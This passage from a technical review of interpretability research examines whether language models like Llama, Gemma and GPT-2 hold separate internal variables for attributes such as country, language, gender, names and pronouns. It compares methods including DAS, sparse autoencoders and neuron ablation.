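| Replace the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained to isolate | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS learns a subspace that changes the target attribute when swapped, but its training doesn't penalize changes to other attributes. Swapping the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The version in the last row adds such a penalty, which removed most of this interference.

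No supervised method could fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. The isolation score also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, it rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

Changing a city's country may sometimes correctly change its language too. If a model works out the language from the country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. Country and language would still be separate variables, and a researcher could change the language without changing the country. In Llama2-7B, however, changing either attribute interfered with the other, so a simple chain from country to language doesn't explain the result.

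### No variable, or a variable the method missed

When isolation fails, the model may have no separate variable for the attribute, or it may have one that the method did not find. A small example shows how easily the second can happen. Suppose a model stores gender $g$ and profession $p$ in two neurons as

$$h_1 = g + p, \qquad h_2 = g - p$$

Copying either neuron from another input can change both attributes. But copying along the direction $(1, 1)$ changes only gender, $g$, and copying along $(1, -1)$ changes only profession, $p$. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the model can't separate the two.

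Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, found something close to this. They tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse, using four public SAEs. For each method, they trained a mask that selects which neurons or features to copy. These are the results for changing the country at layer 1:

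| Method | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Best SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Other three SAEs | 49–86% | 24–36% | 43–59% |
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% |

DAS found subspaces that separated country from continent about 95% of the time in each of the first seven layers. The two attributes would look entangled if we examined only neurons and SAE features.

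The failure to isolate attributes was partly due to SAEs not reproducing activations exactly. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activations with an SAE's reconstruction and changed nothing else, GPT-2 kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities with the best SAE and 1% with the worst.

The training and test pairs for DAS came from the same 40 cities, so the learned subspace may depend on those cities. DAS may also have joined two directions that the model doesn't normally connect, so the model may not use that subspace as its country variable.

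Later comparisons mostly agree on how the methods rank. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which covered four tasks and five models, DAS was best at locating causal variables, and SAE features were no better than neurons. *SAEBench* (2025) made the city test a standard part of SAE evaluation. *C2R* (2026), a newer way of training SAEs, reduces two known faults in how SAEs divide up concepts, but it isolates attributes only about as well as the SAE it modifies.

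A method can also miss information by editing the wrong tokens. The Llama2-7B experiments edited only the last token of each name, although information about a city may be spread over several tokens. *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to find the relevant tokens, so researchers don't have to try every position.

Models may also represent attributes along curves. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), nonlinear methods substantially improved on earlier results in the same benchmark's causal-variable track. This may mean linear methods had missed real variables. But flexible nonlinear maps can also fit an algorithm to a model with random weights, so a higher score from a nonlinear method is weaker evidence.

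Only repeated failures to change one attribute without changing another can support the claim that a model has no separate variable for each. Country and language in Llama2-7B are a reasonable candidate for such a pair, because five supervised methods with different training objectives all failed to separate them. However, all five searched for neurons or straight directions at one text position, so they could all have missed separate variables stored in another way.

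### Is gender one variable?

A model might use one gender variable for both "sister" and "nurse", separate variables for each, or no variable for one of them. This matters for removing bias because, if both words set the same variable, an edit that stops "nurse" from leading to "she" could also damage the link from "sister" to "she".

Veloso and Schütze looked for circuits for factual and stereotypical gender in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. The model has to produce a pronoun in half of their eight tasks, as in "The sister is nice, isn't", and a gender word in the rest, as in "The gender of the nurse is? Answer:". The tasks also differ in what indicates the gender, such as a name, a word like "sister" or a stereotype.

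To find each circuit, they paired every prompt with a version of the opposite gender and scored each connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial z_v}$$

The first factor is the difference in $u$'s output between the two prompts. The second is how sensitive the loss is at $v$, averaged over $m = 5$ steps from one prompt to the other. They kept enough of the highest-scoring connections for the circuit to recover at least 80% of the model's behaviour on the task, a share called the circuit's faithfulness.

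They then tested each circuit on the other tasks. In Llama, the gender-word tasks gave these results, where each column is a circuit and each row is the task they tested it on:

| Source of the gender | Pronoun circuit | Name circuit | Factual-word circuit | Stereotype circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Name | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Factual word | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
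| Stereotype | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The circuit for stereotypes fully recovers performance on the task of getting "female" from "she", and does better than the circuit found for that task. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled.

But the reverse test gives only 0.42, and the two circuits share just 8% of the connections found in either. One explanation is that the stereotype circuit is much larger. If the pronoun circuit lay entirely inside it, an 8% overlap would make the stereotype circuit about twelve times as large. A large circuit can perform an easy task because the connections that task needs are among the many it includes. The stereotype circuit contains enough to handle factual gender, but it could still use separate variables for the two kinds of gender.

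In Llama, the circuits differ more by what the model has to produce than by whether the gender is factual. When the model has to produce a gender word, the factual-word and stereotype circuits share 42% of their connections. The factual-word circuits for producing a gender word and for producing a pronoun share only 14%. The model could have separate gender variables for the two outputs, or one variable followed by different steps for writing "Female" and "she".

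At least some components affect both outputs. One neuron in layer 29 of Olmo was among the most important for several pronoun and gender-word tasks. Depending on its sign, the neuron's output makes words like "she" and "her" more likely relative to "he" and "his", or the reverse.

### Switching off gender neurons

Veloso and Schütze also switched off the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped gender words. They then counted how often each model still preferred the expected word, such as "she" for a nurse or a sister. Setting neurons to zero was their main test, and Veloso and Schütze also report results for setting them to their average value:

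| Model | Edit | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 78.8% | 100% |
| Llama | 50 neurons set to zero | 52.5% | 89.6% |
| Llama | 50 neurons set to average | 68.8% | 98.9% |
| Olmo | None | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| Olmo | 50 neurons set to zero | 66.3% | 93.4% |
| Olmo | 50 neurons set to average | 61.3% | 73.1% |

Zeroing the neurons weakened stereotypes in both models but also caused mistakes about factual gender. The probabilities changed more than the preferences did. In Llama, the average gap between the masculine and feminine words on factual prompts fell from 43.8 to 18.0 points. This edit would look like an improvement on a benchmark that tests only stereotypes, because the factual mistakes wouldn't show up.

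Two controls support the view that these neurons have a shared function. Switching off 50 random neurons in Llama had almost no effect. Switching off neurons that were important only for stereotypes didn't change any of Llama's preferences.

The damage to factual answers depends heavily on the replacement value, though. With averages instead of zeros, Llama's stereotyped answers fell by 10 points and its factual answers by only 1. In Olmo, switching from zeros to averages made the factual damage much worse. These results therefore don't give a single measure of how entangled factual and stereotyped gender are.

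Some of the neurons also affect whether Olmo produces a pronoun, as well as the pronoun's gender. After Veloso and Schütze zeroed five of them, the total number of personal pronouns in Olmo's top ten predictions across the stereotyped prompts fell from 308 to 130, while the number of verbs rose from 232 to 344.

### Less bias with names intact

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions. In five separate tasks, they asked it to label names by gender or race, and professions by gender, race or level of education. Labelling a name counts as legitimate recognition, while always labelling nurses "female" counts as bias.

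They selected 100 SAE features per layer in two ways. Attribution estimates how much the probability of the model's label $y$ depends on a feature $f$:

$$\log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid f = 0)$$

Correlation picks features that tend to be active for a given label, whether or not they affect the answer. Shan and Mueller set the selected features to zero and measured how far the labels $P$ for each profession were from a reference distribution $R$:

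$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

The reference gives every label the same share for gender and race, and is based on US labour statistics for education. Lower values count as less bias.

| Features removed | Name accuracy | Profession bias (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender: attribution, from names | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender: correlation, from names | 87.5% | 0.656 |
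| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race: attribution, from names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race: correlation, from names | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race: correlation, from professions | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Removing the attribution features lowered gender bias by 6% and race bias by 34%, with little or no loss of accuracy on names. But it increased education bias, raising the KL score from 1.692 to 2.969, because Gemma started answering "Bachelor" for almost everything. Before the edit, it gave counsellors a master's degree 75% of the time. Afterwards, it gave them a bachelor's degree 86% of the time and never a master's. Removing the correlation features instead lowered the score to 1.172.

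Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms behind stereotypes are independent of those behind recognition. The gender result supports this only weakly, because the improvement is small and the results for most professions didn't change. It is also odd that removing the features didn't much reduce accuracy on names, since Shan and Mueller chose them for their effect on labelling names. If the features encoded a name's gender, removing them should have made names harder to label, unless other parts of the model also encode it.

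The features don't look much like representations of gender or race. The clearest examples respond to dates, numbers, code and technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups. But the prompts were lists of names or jobs in a rigid format, and the features may have been responding to that format. If so, removing them changed how the model filled in a list.

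Other checks gave mixed results. Removing the attribution features for gender and professions raised the output's perplexity (how unpredictable it is to another language model) by 70.5%. When the model had to write the label before each word instead of after it, every race edit lowered accuracy and increased bias. Most gender edits still reduced bias in this format, but they also lowered accuracy.

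Shan and Mueller also tested the gender edits on sentences where the model has to identify whom a pronoun refers to. On 240 sentences that contradict a job stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% when attribution was used to choose the features to edit. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the list task. But the other three ways of choosing features did nearly as well, at 78.3–78.9%, including one that had slightly increased bias in the list task, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on finding a particular set of stereotype features.

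### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| | Veloso and Schütze | Shan and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| What they removed | 10 or 50 neurons in total | 100 SAE features per layer |
| Factual test | Pronouns, gender words and other completions | Labels for names |
| Stereotype test | Completions for jobs and character traits | Labels for jobs |
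| Main measures | Probabilities and preferences | Accuracy and spread of labels |

They can't easily be compared on the same model, because Shan and Mueller found that the existing SAEs for Llama didn't give usable attribution scores.

Different measures alone could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model has a single gender variable, which "sister" sets strongly and "nurse" weakly. If the log odds of "she" over "he" are 4 for "sister" and 1 for "nurse", the probabilities of "she" are 98% and 73%. An edit that halves the variable lowers them to 88% and 62%. The 10-point drop for "sister" looks like entanglement, but accuracy on factual gender is unchanged because "she" is still the more likely answer. The probability for "nurse" is now closer to 50%, so small differences between prompts will more often change which pronoun is more likely, and the measured bias will fall.

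Shan and Mueller show that, in Gemma and with one prompt format, a researcher can reduce bias in job labels without losing accuracy on names. This is useful for reducing bias, whatever the mechanism, but the model could produce this pattern without separate variables for recognition and stereotypes.

Veloso and Schütze show that zeroing the neurons that most influence stereotypes also damages how Llama and Olmo handle factual gender. This result doesn't require a shared variable either, because one neuron can contribute to several variables. For example, DAS could separate country from continent when interventions on neurons could not. Veloso and Schütze's evidence is strongest against ablating neurons to remove bias, which is also what they mainly warn against.

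A more direct test would use sentences in which stereotyped and stated gender conflict, such as "The male nurse is nice, isn't". Researchers could train one swap to change only the stereotyped gender and another to change only the stated gender, then test both on held-out jobs and family words. If both swaps worked, researchers could control the two attributes separately. If every method failed in the same model, it would become more likely that the model uses one variable for both.

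### Masculine, feminine and neutral neurons

A variable with two values also has no obvious place for "they". *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for separate masculine, feminine and neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It assigned a neuron to a category if the neuron was clearly more active on sentences of that category than on sentences of the other two. It then tested the models by asking them to rewrite sentences in a given gender with the neurons for the other two switched off.

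The side effects were small, but most of the intended changes were small too. On the larger of the two datasets, keeping only the feminine neurons in Qwen raised feminine terms by 0.17 percentage points as a share of all words, or about one extra feminine word per 600 words. Masculine and neutral terms fell by 0.04 and 0.09 points. The largest increase for a target gender was 0.89 points, for feminine terms in Llama. Low leakage is weak evidence of selective control unless the target also changes, because an edit that does nothing has no side effects.

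Human ratings were more favourable. With the edit, two annotators judged that the output had the intended gender in 99.0% and 94.4% of cases, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% without it. They disagreed about whether the edit changed the sentences' meaning.

The neutral category worked least well, with neutral terms increasing in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset. You et al. point to the small size of one dataset, but in Llama neutral terms also fell by 0.31 points on the larger one. These models may have no "neutral" variable, and may produce "they" when neither gender is strongly active. Alternatively, the selection method may have missed one because neutral sentences have less in common than sentences full of "she" and "her".

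Most of the selected neurons were in the first few layers, whereas the examples of interpretable neurons that Veloso and Schütze list are in layers 23 to 31. This difference fits how the two studies chose neurons. Selecting neurons by their activity on gendered sentences finds those that respond to gendered words, while selecting them by their influence on the output finds those that help to produce such words, so calling both kinds "gender neurons" hides a difference in what they do.

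### Gender and topic in the same attention heads

Gender can also share components with something that isn't demographic. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studies search models that turn a query and a document into vectors and score how well they match. It compares versions of the same document with masculine, feminine and neutral words.

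They patched activations between versions and traced the score differences caused by the gendered words to a few attention heads in the last layers. Setting those heads to their average output reduced the differences overall, but not some of the largest gaps between gendered and neutral documents. In those cases the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?" A document about a "partner" matches this query better than one about a "husband", regardless of how the model processes gender.

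Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads carry both gender and term matching, because they also attend more to words from the query when a document is relevant. But these models encode each document without seeing the query, so the heads can't be comparing the two texts directly. They may be picking out the words that best indicate what the document is about, and "husband" is one of those words. Other components probably contribute to the matching too, because otherwise averaging these heads should have closed the remaining gaps.

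When Chen and colleagues steered those heads by adding a male–female direction, the scores shifted towards one gender or the other depending on the direction's sign. When they added such a direction to the word vectors at the start of the model, the differences shrank with either sign, which may be an effect of noise. Steering the heads may also have changed how the model matches documents to queries. To find out, researchers would have to steer the heads on documents that mention no people and check whether the rankings stay the same.

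## Whether names and pronouns are handled through gender

A model can produce "she" without representing anyone's gender. Suppose it reads "Mary is a technician. She was tired. The technician said that" and continues with "she". It could have got there in at least four ways:

1. It works out from "Mary" that the technician is female, and later layers turn "female" into "she".
2. It has learned a link from the name Mary to "she", separate from its links for other names.
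3. It repeats the most recent pronoun, whoever that pronoun referred to.
4. When it read "She", it stored the pronoun together with "technician", and the next "technician" retrieves the pair.

In ordinary text these routes usually agree. One biography in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) introduces the actor Ron Masak by name and then as "He" before the model has to predict "his", so a correct answer reveals little about the route. But each route has an intervention that should affect it and leave the others alone:

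| Intervention | Gender variable | Name lookup | Copying | Stored pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write "male" over "female" at "Mary" | he | she | she | she |
| Remove what identifies the name Mary but keep its gender | she | no preference | she | she |
| Add a sentence about a customer who is "he" | she | she | he | she |
| Change the pronoun stored with "technician" to "he" | she | she | she | he |

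These predictions assume the model has only one route. If several are active, intervening on one may only make "she" less likely. A model can also combine routes. It might store either the word "she" or the attribute "female" with "technician". If it stores "female", changing that value to "male" should also turn "mother" into "father" in a later sentence.

### Stored pairs, copying and stereotypes

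*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three hypotheses about how models choose pronouns. The model may copy the most recent pronoun (recency), retrieve the pronoun it has stored with the person (group binding), or follow a stereotype about the occupation. In a typical example, the text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to complete "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." Recency gives "she", group binding gives "they" and the stereotype gives "he".

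People almost never choose the wrong pronoun in this task, but the ten models that Trinley and colleagues tested often did. These were instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy in all ten, for example from 93.6% to 80.4% in Gemma-2-9B and from 90.4% to 48.8% in Llama-3.1-70B. The models also differed in which pronouns they got right most often. With the extra sentence, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97.0% of the time when the answer was "they" and 24.4% when it was "she", while OLMo-2-7B was right 98.8% of the time for "he" and 4.9% for "they".

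To test for the three mechanisms inside the models, Trinley and colleagues built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 examples each. In each set, two of the mechanisms would take the same pronoun from the source sentence, and the third would take a different one. They then ran DAS on six of the models, using a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap. For each mechanism, the table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted pronoun on the set designed to isolate that mechanism. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 33%.

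| Model | Stored pair | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 80% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 79% | 89% | 38% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 75% | 84% | 69% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 70% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 87% | 95% |

Most of these scores are well above chance, but no mechanism is strongest in every model. To check whether the three subspaces are distinct, Trinley and colleagues froze each learned rotation and tested it on all three sets. The recency rotation scored highest on the recency set in every model, at 68–99%. The rotations for stored pairs and stereotypes tended to succeed and fail on the same sets, and they conclude that both rotations correspond to one overlapping subspace.

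The evidence for a subspace specific to stored pairs is weak. On the set built to isolate stored pairs, the stored-pair rotation wasn't the best of the three in any of the six models. A gender variable could explain the overlap with stereotypes. If a model represents "female" in the same place for both "nurse" and a stored "she", a swap trained on one should partly work on the other. But that shared place could also hold just the expected pronoun, rather than gender more broadly.

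### How much of the behaviour the mixture explains

Trinley and colleagues also combined the three mechanisms in a small model of the pronoun choice. If the stored pair, recency and stereotype predict the pronouns $g$, $r$ and $s$, the score for a pronoun $a$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w$ are fitted to the language model's output. Trinley and colleagues report that this mixture accounts for 91–99.5% of the behaviour of all ten models.

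That figure isn't a share of correct predictions. It is a similarity between two probability distributions, the mixture's $P$ and the language model's $Q$:

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This measure is lenient. If the language model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, and the mixture gives them 40% and 60%, the similarity is 0.97 (using base-2 logarithms), even though the two favour different pronouns.

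Simpler mixtures also score highly. With the stereotype term alone, the similarity was between 0.870 and 0.991. The highest of these scores came from OLMo-2-1B, which favours "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurses, when it has no other context. Its stereotype term therefore seems to be a preference for "he" regardless of occupation. Dropping the stored-pair term made little difference in most models and improved the fit in two.

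The mixture also doesn't test the subspaces that DAS found, because Trinley and colleagues got the pronoun distributions by patching the whole residual stream at one layer, without the learned rotations. The good fit is evidence about which pronouns the models favour in which sentences, but it isn't evidence that they combine three separate subspaces to choose a pronoun.

Removing attention heads gave more direct evidence. Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that carry the technician's own pronoun to the answer and set the strongest ones to zero. Removing 11 heads cut accuracy from 94% to 16% in OLMo-2-1B and from 80% to 16% in OLMo-2-7B, while removing 11 random heads had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads did no more damage than removing random ones. Copying the most recent pronoun usually depended on many heads. But in Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single copying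 head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, so copying had been causing wrong answers.

None of the three hypotheses includes a gender variable, though the results don't rule one out. The heads might carry the word "she", the set of forms "she/her/hers", or "female". The DAS experiments can't distinguish these because the prompt always listed "he", "she" and "they" as the options. Researchers could test this by making the same swap and then asking for a word such as "aunt" or "uncle". If the swap changes only pronouns, the variable is narrower than gender. The sentences with "they" suggest a narrower variable, since the model has to track which pronoun the technician uses even when nothing in the text indicates a gender.

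### One direction for names, pronouns and jobs

Trinley and colleagues' sentences contain occupations but no names. For names, Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) found evidence of a shared gender variable in GPT-Neo-1.3B. They asked whether the model uses the same information about a name to choose a pronoun and to complete "My friend Mary is an excellent".

Their method, observable propagation, works backwards through the model's weights. A researcher first chooses an output to explain, such as the score of "she" minus the score of "he". A vector $n$ with 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other token picks out this difference. Suppose information about the name passes through two attention heads, which multiply it by the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and then through the output matrix $W_U$. Its contribution to the difference is

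$$n^\top W_U W_2 W_1 h = y \cdot h, \qquad y = (W_U W_2 W_1)^\top n$$

so $y$ is the direction at the name that matters for this output. The calculation takes the heads' attention as given and approximates MLP layers by linear functions. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled names.

For occupations, Dunefsky and Cohan subtracted the combined score of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor" from that of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary". They compared the resulting directions with the ones for pronouns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities were 0.966 and 0.977 along two paths through the model. On 600 artificial prompts, the name's position along the occupation direction explained 88% of the variation in the score difference between the two groups of jobs.

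The direction also applies to words other than names. In ordinary text, its values were highest on women's names such as Rita and Catherine, and lowest on words such as "husband", "brother", "son" and "male". We would expect this if the model used a gender variable, but not if it linked each name to a pronoun separately. The model may still look up each name in its early layers, as long as it retrieves "female" rather than "she".

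The high similarities between pronouns and jobs are weaker evidence than they appear, because both calculations pass backwards through the same early heads. If $W_2W_1$ mostly responds to a single direction $v$, then $y$ will point along $v$ for almost any output. Researchers could check this by tracing an unrelated output, such as "Monday" minus "Tuesday", through the same heads. If its direction at the name is also close to $v$, the similarity isn't specific to gender.

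Work on GPT-2 Small also suggests that the model transforms a name before it produces a pronoun. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a circuit that completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Attention heads in layers 4 and 6 move information from the name to the word "is", and heads in layers 9 and 10 move it from there to the output. MLP layers matter more in this circuit than in one that only has to repeat a name. This is consistent with the model representing Dave's gender and using it to choose the pronoun, but an MLP could also convert "Dave" directly into "he".

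*Beyond Components* (2025) took directions associated with gender, replaced their values with the average for the opposite gender, and then amplified them. This reversed the model's preference between "he" and "she". On masculine prompts, the difference in scores went from about 2.5 in favour of "he" to about 42 in favour of "she". A reversal is expected if the model has a gender variable, but simply exchanging the values should give a difference of around 2.5 in favour of "she". Because 42 is far outside the normal range, the result shows that these directions can control the pronoun, but not how much they normally contribute to it.

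A model may also detect gender in several places. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Many of the SAE features in its circuit detect gendered names or pronouns. These features might all feed into one gender variable, or they might affect the answer separately.

### Names as individuals

Some tasks require a model to know which name it read, not just the name's gender. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The names are random, so the model also has to handle pairs of the same gender, such as "Mary and Anna".

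The circuit contains 26 attention heads, which carry out three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Other heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, which reduces attention to both occurrences of "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name mover heads copy names. They passed the vector for a name through one of these heads on its own and converted the output into token scores. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The heads could not copy "Mary" from a vector that recorded only "female".

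Later work described the circuit's variables more precisely. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that part of the signal is whether the repeated name comes after "and" in "Mary and John". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations at the end of the sentence. For each of 16 names, it found at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer and nearly inactive when it was the repeated name. This correlation doesn't show that later layers use these features.

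*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) described the same circuit with three attributes: the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. A dictionary built from these labels produced reconstructions that preserved most of the model's performance, and it also allowed edits to one attribute at a time.

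The activations may still contain gender, because when a dictionary has a separate vector for every name, each vector can include what that name shares with others. If the activation for "Mary" consists of a "female" part and a part specific to Mary, the dictionary's entry for Mary will contain both. The circuit for repeating names could then read the individual name from the same activation that the pronoun circuit reads gender from. Dunefsky and Cohan's result is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues', though the two studies used different models.

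Predicting a politician's party also requires information about the specific person, since a name like Nancy doesn't reveal it. Dunefsky and Cohan tested GPT-Neo on 40 Democrats and 40 Republicans, and traced the difference between the model's scores for "Democrat" and "Republican" back to a direction in its activations. This direction explained about 43% of the variation in the model's answers, while the corresponding direction for pronouns explained 94.5%. A linear regression trained on three-quarters of the politicians explained only about 30% of the variation for the rest.

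One explanation is that the model retrieves facts about each politician separately and never represents "Democrat" and "Republican" on a common scale at the point they examined. But their linear approximation may be less accurate for party than for gender, or the model may have learned little about some of these politicians. Either problem would lower the score even if the model had a party variable.

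### Names of uncertain gender

Most experiments use names like Mary and John, for which a model would give the same answer whether it looked up the pronoun for each name or used a gender variable. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) used 470 first names that ranged from almost always male to almost always female in US records. The study obtained a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and excluded first names so that the direction wouldn't be fitted to them.

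A classifier given only a name's position along this direction did about as well as one given the whole activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, both were right about 75% of the time. In OLMo-7B, the classifier using only the direction did slightly better, at 81% against 77%. A direction found from words like "she" and "he" also separates first names by gender, which is what we would expect if names and pronouns shared a variable.

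An and colleagues also asked each model whether a person with a given name was male or female, and compared the answer with the direction and the records:

| Correlation between | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the records | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| The gender direction and the records | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| The gender direction and the model's answer | 0.60 | 0.42 |

If this direction were the only route from name to answer, it should predict the models' answers better than it does. The answers follow the records much more closely than the direction does, so the models probably use information that the direction misses. That information could be links for individual names, or a gender variable that the nine word pairs captured poorly. The correlation between the direction and the answers may also be weaker because An and colleagues measured the direction in Wikipedia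 sentences and the answers in a short question.

Next they added an occupation, as in "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" Occupations held mostly by women made "female" more likely, and those held mostly by men made it less likely. The activation at the second "Jody" moved along the gender direction in the same way. The effect was largest for names of ambiguous gender, except in OLMo-7B.

If a single variable added up evidence from the name and the job, the job would change the probability less for strongly gendered names. For example, if "nurse" adds 1 to the log odds of "female", the probability rises from 50% to 73% for a name whose log odds start at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% for a name whose log odds start at 4. The smaller change therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the context of strongly gendered names. But "nurse" could also make "female" more likely directly,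 without the shift at "Jody" affecting the answer.

An and colleagues' test on biographies doesn't settle this either. They put each of the 470 names into the same 7,560 biographies and asked four models for the person's occupation. In Llama, women's names made correct answers more likely for dietitians and less likely for pastors. A name's position along the gender direction matched these effects only roughly. For nurses, accuracy correlated at 0.66 with how female the name was, but the probability of "nurse" correlated at only 0.12 with the name's position along the direction. These are all correlations, so the next step would be to keep the name and change only its value along the gender direction.

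### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

We have been treating gender and individual names as alternatives, but a model can use both, even if they occupy the same few dimensions. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment about animals that shows how:

1. A model has a thousand features for animals, such as elephant and parrot. Each has its own direction, and only a few are active at a time.
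2. All these directions lie in a space of only fifty dimensions. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span this space, so every animal is a particular combination of attributes.
3. Some of the model's circuits read animals. For example, one recalls facts about elephants.
4. Other circuits read attributes. One infers that a furry animal could be a problem for someone with allergies, and another uses the same size direction for houses.
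5. Since later computations read both, the animals and the attributes are all model features.

The activation $h$ can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, with $c_i$ and $c'_j$ for the values that the circuits read:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

It can't be the sum of both, because that would be $2h$. A dictionary could include all 1,050 directions at half strength, but its values would not be the ones the circuits read. So although every feature in this model is linear, no dictionary can rebuild the activation from all of them at their correct values.

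The choice of dictionary also affects how complicated each circuit looks. If the dictionary consists of animals, a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections, one for each animal. If it consists of attributes, a circuit for facts about elephants has fifty connections. Each circuit reads only one direction, but neither dictionary makes both circuits look simple.

The same thing can happen with four names and two attributes. Let gender $g$ be +1 for women's names and −1 for men's, and let region $r$ be +1 for names common in Britain and −1 for names common in Egypt. One circuit reads $g$ to choose a pronoun. Another recalls facts about the name Mary, and is active only when the sum of the two attributes exceeds 1:

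| Name | $(g, r)$ | Gender circuit: $g$ | Mary circuit: $\max(0,\ g + r - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Fatima | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| John | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Ahmed | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

Copying John's gender into Mary's activation gives (−1, 1), which is John's activation. The pronoun changes to "he", but the Mary circuit also switches off. This would fail an isolation test because more than gender changed, even though gender is a real variable in this model. Erasing gender also fails to isolate it, because Mary and John both become (0, 1) and the model can't tell them apart.

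The swap also can't distinguish this model from one without a gender circuit. Suppose the second model has a separate circuit for each name, where the circuits for Mary and Fatima produce "she" and those for John and Ahmed produce "he". Copying John's gender into Mary's activation again turns it into John's activation, so the model answers "he".

A new name can distinguish the two models. Suppose Anna is equally common in both regions, at (1, 0). The gender circuit receives 1 and produces "she". The Mary circuit gives $\max(0,\ 1 + 0 - 1) = 0$, and the other name circuits are also inactive, so the second model favors neither pronoun. Running this test on a real model requires names that differ from the training names in more than their spelling.

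### Does such a model have a notion of an elephant?

Critics of the thought experiment object that the model has no separate notion of an elephant. If "elephant" is only a sum of more basic attributes, such as large, grey and not furry, the model can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, or distinguish a small, furry, pink elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. The four names have the same problem, because the model represents any Egyptian woman as (1, −1), which is Fatima, and so can't represent an Egyptian woman called Mary.

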